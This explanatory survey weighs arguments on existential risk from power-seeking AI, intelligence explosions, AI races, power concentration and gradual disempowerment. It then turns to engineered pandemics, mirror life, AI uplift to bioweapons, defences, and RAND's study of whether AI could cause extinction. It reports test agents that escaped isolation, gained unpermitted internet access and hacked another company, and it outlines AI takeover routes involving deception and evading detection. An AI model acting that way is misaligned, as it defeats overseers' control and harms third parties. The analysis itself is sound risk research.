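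Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his figure as a lower bound for takeovers by AI. To test for the other biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. His better reply is that some outcomes depend on a long series of events, and someone who uses a short argument or estimates the overall probability directly can overlook many of them.

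Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, criticizes Carlsmith for asking what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what must happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares has made a similar criticism. In Carlsmith's version, humanity is safe if any one of the six premises fails. If survival instead required six separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 74%. Carlsmith did restate his premises in positive terms, but he kept the same steps, so this does not answer Lifland's criticism.

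Arithmetic can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether danger or safety is the default. Carlsmith also had doubts in the other direction, because his scenario struck him as a very specific way for the future to go and most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. Hadshar's review has a similar limitation, since she interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk and no sceptics. She still concluded that the evidence for misaligned power-seeking was "concerning but inconclusive", partly because the systems of 2023 may not have been capable or goal-directed enough to show it.

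### AI that speeds up AI research

Carlsmith thinks sudden progress would make correction harder, though his argument does not require it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how such progress might happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

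Companies have begun to automate AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan's co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work first-hand but also have a stake in how the public sees it.

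Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

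The main question is whether the AI workforce grows faster than better ideas become harder to find. Economists express this balance as r, roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so the same computers can supply more than twice as much AI labour, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain and the process fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

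Other constraints may well hinder an explosion in AI progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on training delays is lacking.

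Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for signs that AI's self-improvement already sustains itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. In recent years algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled annually, which suggests that 1% more research effort yields about 1% more algorithmic efficiency. For self-improvement to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points must therefore make research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% for each full point.

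Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to only about 0.6% further improvement. If these figures are right, AI is speeding up its own development, but the acceleration cannot continue without more people and computers. The 9% comes from rough reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about four times for one of its models. The researchers think the effect has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

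The two papers are compatible because the estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9% applies to a period in which people still do much of it. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the most extreme forecasts. In the standard equations, growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects that literally, and Ord shows that it does not always follow even in the mathematics. If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce the next, capability cannot reach infinity on any finite date, however large the steps become. That can happen only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Ord expects a period of runaway growth to end when developers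 can shorten that time no further.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that supporters of the hypothesis have not given enough evidence for the sustained growth it requires. His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, the slowest step holds back the rest, and enormous increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. The estimates of r address the first point, though they rest on little data, and the second is still open. His objections are strongest against the claim that machines will race to unlimited intelligence. A tenfold speed-up lasting two years would fall far short of that, but it would still produce two decades of progress in the time a legislature might take to pass one law.

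Speed matters for safety because research on controlling AI, public debate and legislation may not accelerate as much as AI itself. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a milder possibility, in which AI becomes very good at optimising AI without improving as quickly at other things, and the outside world notices much less.

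### Competition between developers

Scher and colleagues describe a collective action problem that keeps companies developing advanced AI despite the possible danger. A developer that stops gives up profits and influence, but the danger remains because others continue. They report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him.

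Safety measures can cost money or make a system less useful, so careful developers may fall behind. The more developers there are, the more likely at least one is to risk going without them. Governments face the same pressure. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they want a treaty that covers every country.

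In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that racing could start a war. Outsiders can count missiles but cannot measure an AI system's abilities, so two governments may both think they are ahead. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may also decide to attack while it still can. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, which suggests that American fears are creating part of the race. They also report doubts about the value of winning, since some analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough and others expect countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

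Competition can also reward caution, because customers avoid unreliable products and companies have to pay for the damage they cause. These incentives are strongest when the harm is visible and falls on people who can sue or shop elsewhere. They are weakest for a small chance of a disaster that would affect everyone, most of whom have no dealings with the company.

### Seizure of power by a few people

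A group of people could also use AI to take permanent control. Chan and colleagues argue that political checks work only while no party can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive. Officials or executives with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to manipulate key decision-makers.

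Replacing the people who do the work of government with AI could matter even more. Past rulers have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people to seize or keep power. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger and could increase it, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a dictator.

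Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk from AI. The hardest part of this argument to establish is that the regime would be permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen to foreign rivals, rebellions and succession struggles, and it is unclear whether AI would protect a regime against all of them. Chan and colleagues note that rivals may acquire similar AI quickly enough to preserve some balance of power.

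### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through steady improvements in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. Governments have had to give citizens some attention because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and businesses have needed people as employees and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions can do well while neglecting people. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible, and any company or country that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't.

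Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. She quotes Ord as saying that by a catastrophe he means a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. That may explain why the place of gradual loss of influence in his table is so uncertain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to this outcome, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

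*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts, which share the strong assumption that AI advances without interruption while people lose their influence. People who lose their jobs can still vote, strike or riot, and they would probably do so long before they had no power left. Elected governments could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments become less responsive as they depend less on human labour, and that a country which slows down still has to compete with those that don't. Their argument is therefore most convincing if the change is slow enough to avoid a revolt but too fast for politics to keep up, and nobody knows how wide that range of speeds is.

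### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. New methods must first be turned into useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work, which is slow. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. A survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues supports the comparison so far. Of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

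Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is limited by the access and permissions people give it. They expect people to grant these cautiously, trusting a system with important roles only after it has proved itself in minor ones. They think companies can control AI without perfecting its goals, with familiar methods such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They also expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, which would slow the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

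If they are right, Carlsmith's third and fifth premises are much less likely, because developers would have easy ways to keep systems in check and decades to improve them. But a good record in minor roles is weak evidence of safety if a system behaves well only until it has more to gain by misbehaving. Restricting a system's access addresses that problem better, provided the restrictions hold against a system that is better at hacking than the people who set them.

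Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is also less reassuring if the danger begins inside AI companies, which adopt their own products faster than anyone. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation during a test set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. These were internal agents, so they could cause harm before any customer adopted them.

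## How biotechnology could cause a global catastrophe

Ord ranks engineered pandemics second among the dangers he names. Unlike an AI takeover, a pandemic is a familiar kind of disaster. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that the 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people, and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century. The fear is that biotechnology will allow people to cause a worse pandemic than these, or to start an equally bad one on purpose.

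Pathogens are unusual among weapons because they copy themselves. Doing twice as much damage with bombs takes roughly twice as many bombs. But if each person with a disease infects two others, one case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than a million in the twentieth. The size of the disaster therefore depends very little on the amount released, so a small group or a single accident could affect the whole world.

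The tools of biology are also getting cheaper. Ord reported in *The Precipice* that the cost of reading a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. Reading a genome is much easier than making a working pathogen, so this figure overstates how far the barriers to an attack have fallen. However, other techniques have improved too.

These tools are hard to restrict because medicine needs them. A vaccine designer has to understand how a virus gets past the immune system, as would anyone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous. Nuclear physics also has both good and bad uses, but a nuclear bomb requires rare materials that inspectors can count. Biology laboratories, by contrast, are common, and nearly all of their work is worthwhile.

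No known disease combines extreme lethality, easy spread, resistance to treatment and worldwide reach. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that each of these traits exists in some disease, and they worry that biotechnology could combine them. Whether such a disease could kill everyone is a much harder question than whether it could cause a global catastrophe, which the 1918 flu already did by some definitions.

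### How many people could start a pandemic

Ord's main argument about the future concerns the number of people who could start a pandemic. Very few people want to kill on a vast scale, but as more people gain the ability, the chance grows that one of them is among those few. A simple formula expresses this:

expected successful attacks per year = people able to attempt one × share of them willing to try in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

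The following example uses invented numbers. The share of people willing to try is 1 in 100,000 throughout.

| Situation | People able | Chance of success | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool of experts | 1,000 | 10% | 0.001 a year (one in 1,000 years) |
| Pool grows a hundredfold | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 a year (one in 10 years) |
| Same growth, but newcomers are less skilled | 100,000 | 10% for the first 1,000, 1% for the rest | 0.011 a year (one in 92 years) |
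| Pool grows a hundredfold and defences improve | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 a year (one in 1,000 years) |

In the first situation, the chance of at least one successful attack in a century is just under 10%. In the second it is almost 100%, although nobody's intentions have changed. The third row shows that the number of people alone can be misleading, because most of the extra people may be much worse at the task. The last row shows that better defences could cancel out the growth in numbers if they made success a hundred times less likely.

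The number of people who could misuse viral genomes is very uncertain. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to do so. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that including private companies could multiply the total by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, started from a larger population but estimated only 40 to 70. Sharkey's lowest figure is more than 85 times Montague's highest. They disagreed about how difficult part of the laboratory work is and whether colleagues would notice somebody doing it at night.

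Willingness is just as hard to estimate. Olvera argues that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a contagious disease or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would be hard to hide. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. This explains well why armies and ordinary terrorists have so rarely used disease, but it does not apply to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care who they are.

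Scholars disagree about whether any capable group has ever wanted to cause human extinction. The best-known proposed example is the Aum Shinrikyo cult. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons for this purpose, and Ord makes a similar claim, but the philosopher David Thorstad says that research on the cult contradicts them. Some fringe environmental groups have called for the end of humanity, but they never had the means to bring it about.

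In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) also objects that Ord's argument assumes what it needs to prove. A larger pool raises the risk of an existential catastrophe only if the people in it can make a pathogen capable of causing one, and Ord gives little evidence that they will soon be able to. Thorstad cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. This is a strong objection to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, but a weaker one to the claim that a larger pool makes a global catastrophe more likely, because a global catastrophe would not require a pathogen able to end humanity.

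### Estimates of the risk of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three separate ways. They called the results rough first guesses, meant to show the order of magnitude. The last two rows show their annual figures converted to risk per century.

| Method | Estimated risk of extinction | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants (engineered pandemic by 2100) | 2% | 1 in 50 |
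| Risk from research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% per century | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from past wars and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% per century | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 |

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. People who attend such a conference probably worry about these risks more than most, and nobody had tested their accuracy as forecasters.

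The second estimate starts from a US risk assessment of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The assessment put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

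The estimate is proportional to the last figure, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The estimate would be a hundred times higher if the true figure were one in a hundred, and zero if no laboratory pathogen could have that effect. Thorstad notes that the assessment did not mention existential risk, and that the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

The third method uses a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the size of an event makes it less likely by the same ratio. Earlier researchers had found that this ratio is about three for deaths from chemical and biological attacks. More exactly, the share of attacks that kill more than x people is x^(−0.5). For x = 5 billion, this share is about 0.000014, or 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of those killing more than 5 billion people would lead to extinction.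 This gives a probability of extinction of 0.0000014 a year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century.

They did the same for war, using an exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war begins every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the wars that large, and that a tenth of these biological wars would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 20,000 per century.

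The conclusion is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the data. An attack that kills five billion people would be a billion times deadlier than the anthrax letters, and the estimate assumes that the same pattern holds up to that scale. Over that range, a small error in the exponent changes the result considerably. If the exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate for terrorism would be about nine times lower, and if it were 0.4, about nine times higher. There is also no strong reason to expect the pattern to hold that far, because most past attacks used substances that don't spread between people, while an attack on that scale would have to use one that does.

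Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for terrorism assumes one attack a year, and the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person. But only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they counted from 1972 to 2014 caused any deaths. If the formula should apply only to fatal attacks, the estimate is about forty times too high.

Thorstad thinks that they give little credible support even for these low figures. He adds that the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord is still orders of magnitude below Ord's own. Ord's 1 in 30 is more than 200 times the highest result from the third method, although it also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Natural pandemics may not follow a simple power law. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, one analyst reported that a curve that falls more steeply for the largest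 pandemics fitted the historical data well and gave much lower probabilities for the most extreme ones.

These objections all suggest that the third estimate is too high, but it could also be too low. Past attackers had only the technology of their time, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is that advanced weapons may become much easier to build. So the estimates cannot show that Ord is wrong about the next hundred years, though they do show that his figure depends almost entirely on what he expects from new technology rather than on the record of past attacks.

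### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest example of a biological danger with no precedent. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main components, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these components reversed.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought scientists could build within 10 to 30 years. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they now wanted to prevent.

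The immune system recognises many threats by their shape, much as a glove fits only one hand, so it might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that antibodies would probably not work against one and that antibiotics might not either. Animals and crops could be just as vulnerable, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not detect a mirror bacterium. If all this is right, it could spread through the environment as well as between people, causing disease and crop failures at the same time.

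The evidence is indirect, because the only way to test a complete mirror bacterium would be to make one. Scientists can study how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules and infer how it would respond to a whole bacterium. The bacterium might also be unable to use much of the food around it, because its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. The warning does not apply to all mirror life. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because they could not use the cells of ordinary organisms to reproduce.

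Many scientists have taken the warning seriously. In 2025 *Nature* quoted the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38 authors, as saying that nearly everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland writes that no research group is known to be trying to create it, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019.

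Agreement on the goal does not settle where research should stop. Mirror versions of single proteins may make good drugs, because they last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Separately, some biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch to understand how cells work. Neither project is dangerous in itself, but success in both could make a mirror cell easier to create. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that such work might unintentionally help make mirror life possible. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that further progress could enable more people to do so.

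*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Others have begun to work on defence, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Prevention still looks much more promising than defence. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, and because every route to one appears to need years of difficult research, scientists and their funders have a real chance of keeping it that way.

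### Two effects of AI

AI could increase biological risk by enabling more people to carry out an attack and raising their chance of success. It could also enable people who are already capable of an attack to cause greater harm, making each successful attack worse even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes three technical barriers that currently make an attack by a lone individual very unlikely. The attacker would have to identify a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic, acquire specialised laboratory skills, and plan the operation without getting caught. Future AI systems might weaken each barrier, for example by coaching a beginner through laboratory work as an experienced colleague would.

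Modest help from AI at every stage of an attack could greatly increase the overall chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes ten steps and that a failure at any of them ends it. An expert with a 90% chance of passing each step would complete all ten about 35% of the time. A novice with a 50% chance at each step would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the expert would be about 350 times as likely to succeed. If AI raised the novice's chance at each step from 50% to 70%, the novice's overall chance would rise to about 2.8%, nearly thirty times as high as before.

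The same arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt, because if one step depends on manual skill and a novice passes it only 1% of the time whatever advice a chatbot gives, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%. Much of the disagreement about the first effect is over whether such a step exists. Biosecurity practitioners tend to think it does, while many AI researchers focus on how much of the rest of the process a chatbot could explain. Measuring how much chatbots help people requires trials with real novices.

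Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it may not give attackers more reason to choose disease over other weapons. That is reassuring about attackers who are choosing among weapons, but less so about the few who specifically want a pandemic.

The second effect comes mainly from specialised tools that biologists use to design or modify molecules and genomes. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, said that "AI bio is not one thing". The distinction matters for safety because a company can train a chatbot to refuse a beginner's dangerous questions, but refusals do less to stop an expert, whose harmful request may look just like ordinary research. However, Olvera notes that nobody has shown that engineered pathogens work as weapons, so a better design on a computer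 might still fail in practice.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law implies that most deaths come from the rarest and largest events. If so, the second effect could matter more even if it helps only a few people. It is also harder to study, because nobody can safely test whether a new design is worse than anything in nature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found existing research on both chatbots and biological tools immature and often speculative, and concluded that the systems then available posed no immediate risk. Much more capable models have appeared since.

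### Vaccines, clean air and early detection

Defences can prevent a pathogen from spreading or reduce the number of people it kills, but the main difficulty is having them ready in time. An outbreak that began with one case and doubled every five days would reach eight billion people after 33 doublings, or less than six months, if nothing slowed it. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and fewer remain to infect, but even a vaccine developed in under a year, as for Covid-19, could arrive too late for a faster and deadlier disease.

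Vaccine developers can save time by preparing a general template before an outbreak and adapting it once they know the pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour such templates because an attacker might design a pathogen to defeat existing vaccines. But factories still have to produce billions of doses, and people have to accept them. A template also helps little if the immune system cannot recognise the pathogen well, a problem scientists fear mirror bacteria would pose.

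Early detection by sequencing means reading the genetic material in samples, for example from patients or sewage, without choosing in advance which pathogen to look for. It could reveal an unknown disease before doctors noticed unusual symptoms. If an outbreak doubles every five days, finding it at a thousand cases instead of a million gives governments about 50 more days to respond. The extra time helps only if they act on the warning, and sequencing equipment made for natural DNA might miss a mirror organism.

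Clean indoor air and protective masks work even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Filters and ventilation remove airborne particles whatever they contain. In an interview with Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie said that a reusable mask might eventually cost $10 and last 20 years in storage, or 50 cents per person a year. One for each of about 340 million Americans would then cost about $170 million a year, less than 2% of the $10 billion that he says the country spends annually on missile defence. Cleaning the air in most buildings would take far longer and cost much more. Neither measure would stop a disease that spreads mainly through food, water or insects.

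Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions on movement and contact in Wuhan and the surrounding province cut Covid-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. This is good evidence that changes in behaviour can slow an outbreak sharply, even without a vaccine. It is less clear how long people could keep up such restrictions against a much deadlier disease, when food, power and water would depend on workers willing to leave home. Masks that reliably protected those workers would help more than almost anything else.

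Spending on general healthcare may protect less against the worst biological attacks than against ordinary ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that bringing health systems everywhere up to basic international standards would cost about $250 billion over a century. They assumed that this would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably be designed to overcome medical treatment. They still judged the spending worthwhile, at between 12 cents and $1,600 for each year of life saved, because they counted the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

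That conclusion depends heavily on how many future lives are counted and how much weight they get. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that calculations of this kind often ignore background risk. If other dangers are likely to end humanity soon anyway, preventing one of them saves far fewer future lives. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave much less weight to later generations, their two lower risk estimates implied a cost of at least $110,000 per year of life saved, more than rich countries usually pay through healthcare. Cheaper and more specific measures, such as masks, could still be cost-effective.

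At present, an attacker with a new and highly contagious pathogen would probably have the advantage, because vaccines take months and most buildings and households lack protection against airborne disease. Defenders could change this, because they can block a pathogen from reaching people's bodies without knowing what it is. But they have to buy masks, install filters and set up sequencing before an outbreak, and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that work on the most severe biological risks receives only a small share of health security funding.

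## Studies of whether AI or a pathogen could kill everyone

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 82 million people alive. To cause extinction, AI or a pathogen would also have to kill those survivors or leave them unable to raise another generation.

### From most people to everyone

These are the numbers of survivors at different death rates, starting from a world population of 8.2 billion.

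| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Even the outcome in the last row might not mean extinction. Michael Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), cites research suggesting that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Much would depend on where they were, because 8,200 people spread evenly over the Earth's land would have about 18,000 square kilometres each and might never meet. But most would probably be in groups, since a remote valley or a closed border would protect everyone inside it.

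*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from RAND, where Vermeer works, says that small groups of survivors would be vulnerable to later disasters, because a failed harvest that a large country could survive might kill everyone in a village. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report warns that the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived to rebuild the population.

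A cause of extinction would also have to reach everywhere people live. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to shipping, and nobody there died of the flu, which killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa. The cause would have to last, too, because people with enough stored food could wait out a danger that passed within a year, but not one that persisted for generations.

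### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer carried out the RAND study with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society as extinction. They then examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberately changing the climate.

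Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. To kill everyone directly, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 people on average, and billions of people live in villages and small towns. Vermeer reports that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI chose its targets to produce the most smoke, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did. He expects some people to survive and perhaps rebuild.

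That finding covers only the number of deaths. The report also considers three ways AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or faked sensor data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the report treats the deception and the break-in as serious risks.

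Altering the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In principle, somebody could manufacture enough of certain powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth too hot for people to live on. Living somewhere remote would give no protection, since everyone shares the same atmosphere. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

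The main obstacle is secrecy. The report says an AI would have to produce chemicals on a huge scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects. That would be very hard, because scientists routinely measure greenhouse gases in the air. In 2018 they found from air samples that someone was making a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Governments would also have time to respond if the warming built up over years.

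The researchers thought a pandemic could plausibly cause human extinction, but they could not determine whether it was likely to.

The report lists four things an AI would need in order to threaten extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over important physical systems through their computers
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
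- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

AI depends on power stations, data centres and the people who repair them. According to the report, this infrastructure would shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people, and the AI would stop working while some people were still alive. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have good reason to keep people alive until machines could do their jobs. An AI that did not care about its own survival would not have that reason, but it would still need to run long enough to kill everyone.

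The RAND researchers conclude that extinction is not plausible in any of the three cases unless somebody intends it, and that even then the obstacles are significant. Scher and colleagues seem to disagree, since they think a superintelligent system might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing other goals. But they have in mind systems that would remake much of the planet for their own purposes, unlike any in RAND's cases. RAND's conclusion is much more convincing for AI systems that have to work with existing weapons and industries than for systems like these.

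The report also acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that one killed people whom another had missed. Even if each method alone would leave survivors, all of them together might not.

### The dispute over pathogens

Sceptics start with past catastrophes. The Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and disease and conquest killed as many as nine in ten in parts of Mexico and Central America during the sixteenth century. People survived in all of these regions. A disease that killed 90% of people everywhere would still leave 820 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

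They also doubt that any pathogen could both spread easily and kill nearly everyone, in every climate, age group and population. Biological traits often trade off, so a change that makes a pathogen deadlier may make it spread less well. Nobody could be confident that a new pathogen would work as planned without testing it widely, and tests on that scale would be hard to hide.

They also cite public health as a reason for doubt. Humanity would survive if even one country contained the disease. The spread of biotechnology, which worries Ord, also enables more people to develop tests, treatments and vaccines, and far more people want to prevent disease than to cause it. This is reassuring only if those defences are ready in time. The argument about a single country is stronger because closing a border early requires no new science.

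However, some of these limits apply only to a single outbreak of a single disease. Vermeer calculates that a 99.99% lethal pathogen would leave more than 800,000 people alive, but he and his colleagues judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone. An attacker could also try more than once, so a long run of failures, or a pandemic with many survivors, would not guarantee that the next attempt would also fail to kill everyone.

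How many more people a second disease would kill depends on why people survived the first. If two diseases each spared one person in a hundred at random, together they would leave one person in 10,000, or 820,000 people. But survival is not random, because people on an island that closed its ports to the first disease would probably escape the second the same way. Adding diseases would reduce the number of people who survived through luck or natural resistance much more than the number who survived through isolation.

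The RAND report assumes that the attacker would go on to find and kill isolated groups. The attacker would then have to run a worldwide campaign while society collapsed, as well as design a disease. It is hard to imagine a cult or even an army doing this, since its own members would be falling ill. An AI could not catch the disease, which is the best reason to think that AI and biotechnology together might threaten extinction when neither would alone. But the AI would need robots or willing helpers, and a power supply that would keep working without the people who normally maintain it.

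The Observatory thinks RAND puts too much weight on the need for robots, because an AI could hire or trick people into doing the physical work. That is plausible at the start of an attack, when money still has value and nobody knows what the work is for, but much less plausible near the end, when the few survivors would have strong reason to be suspicious.

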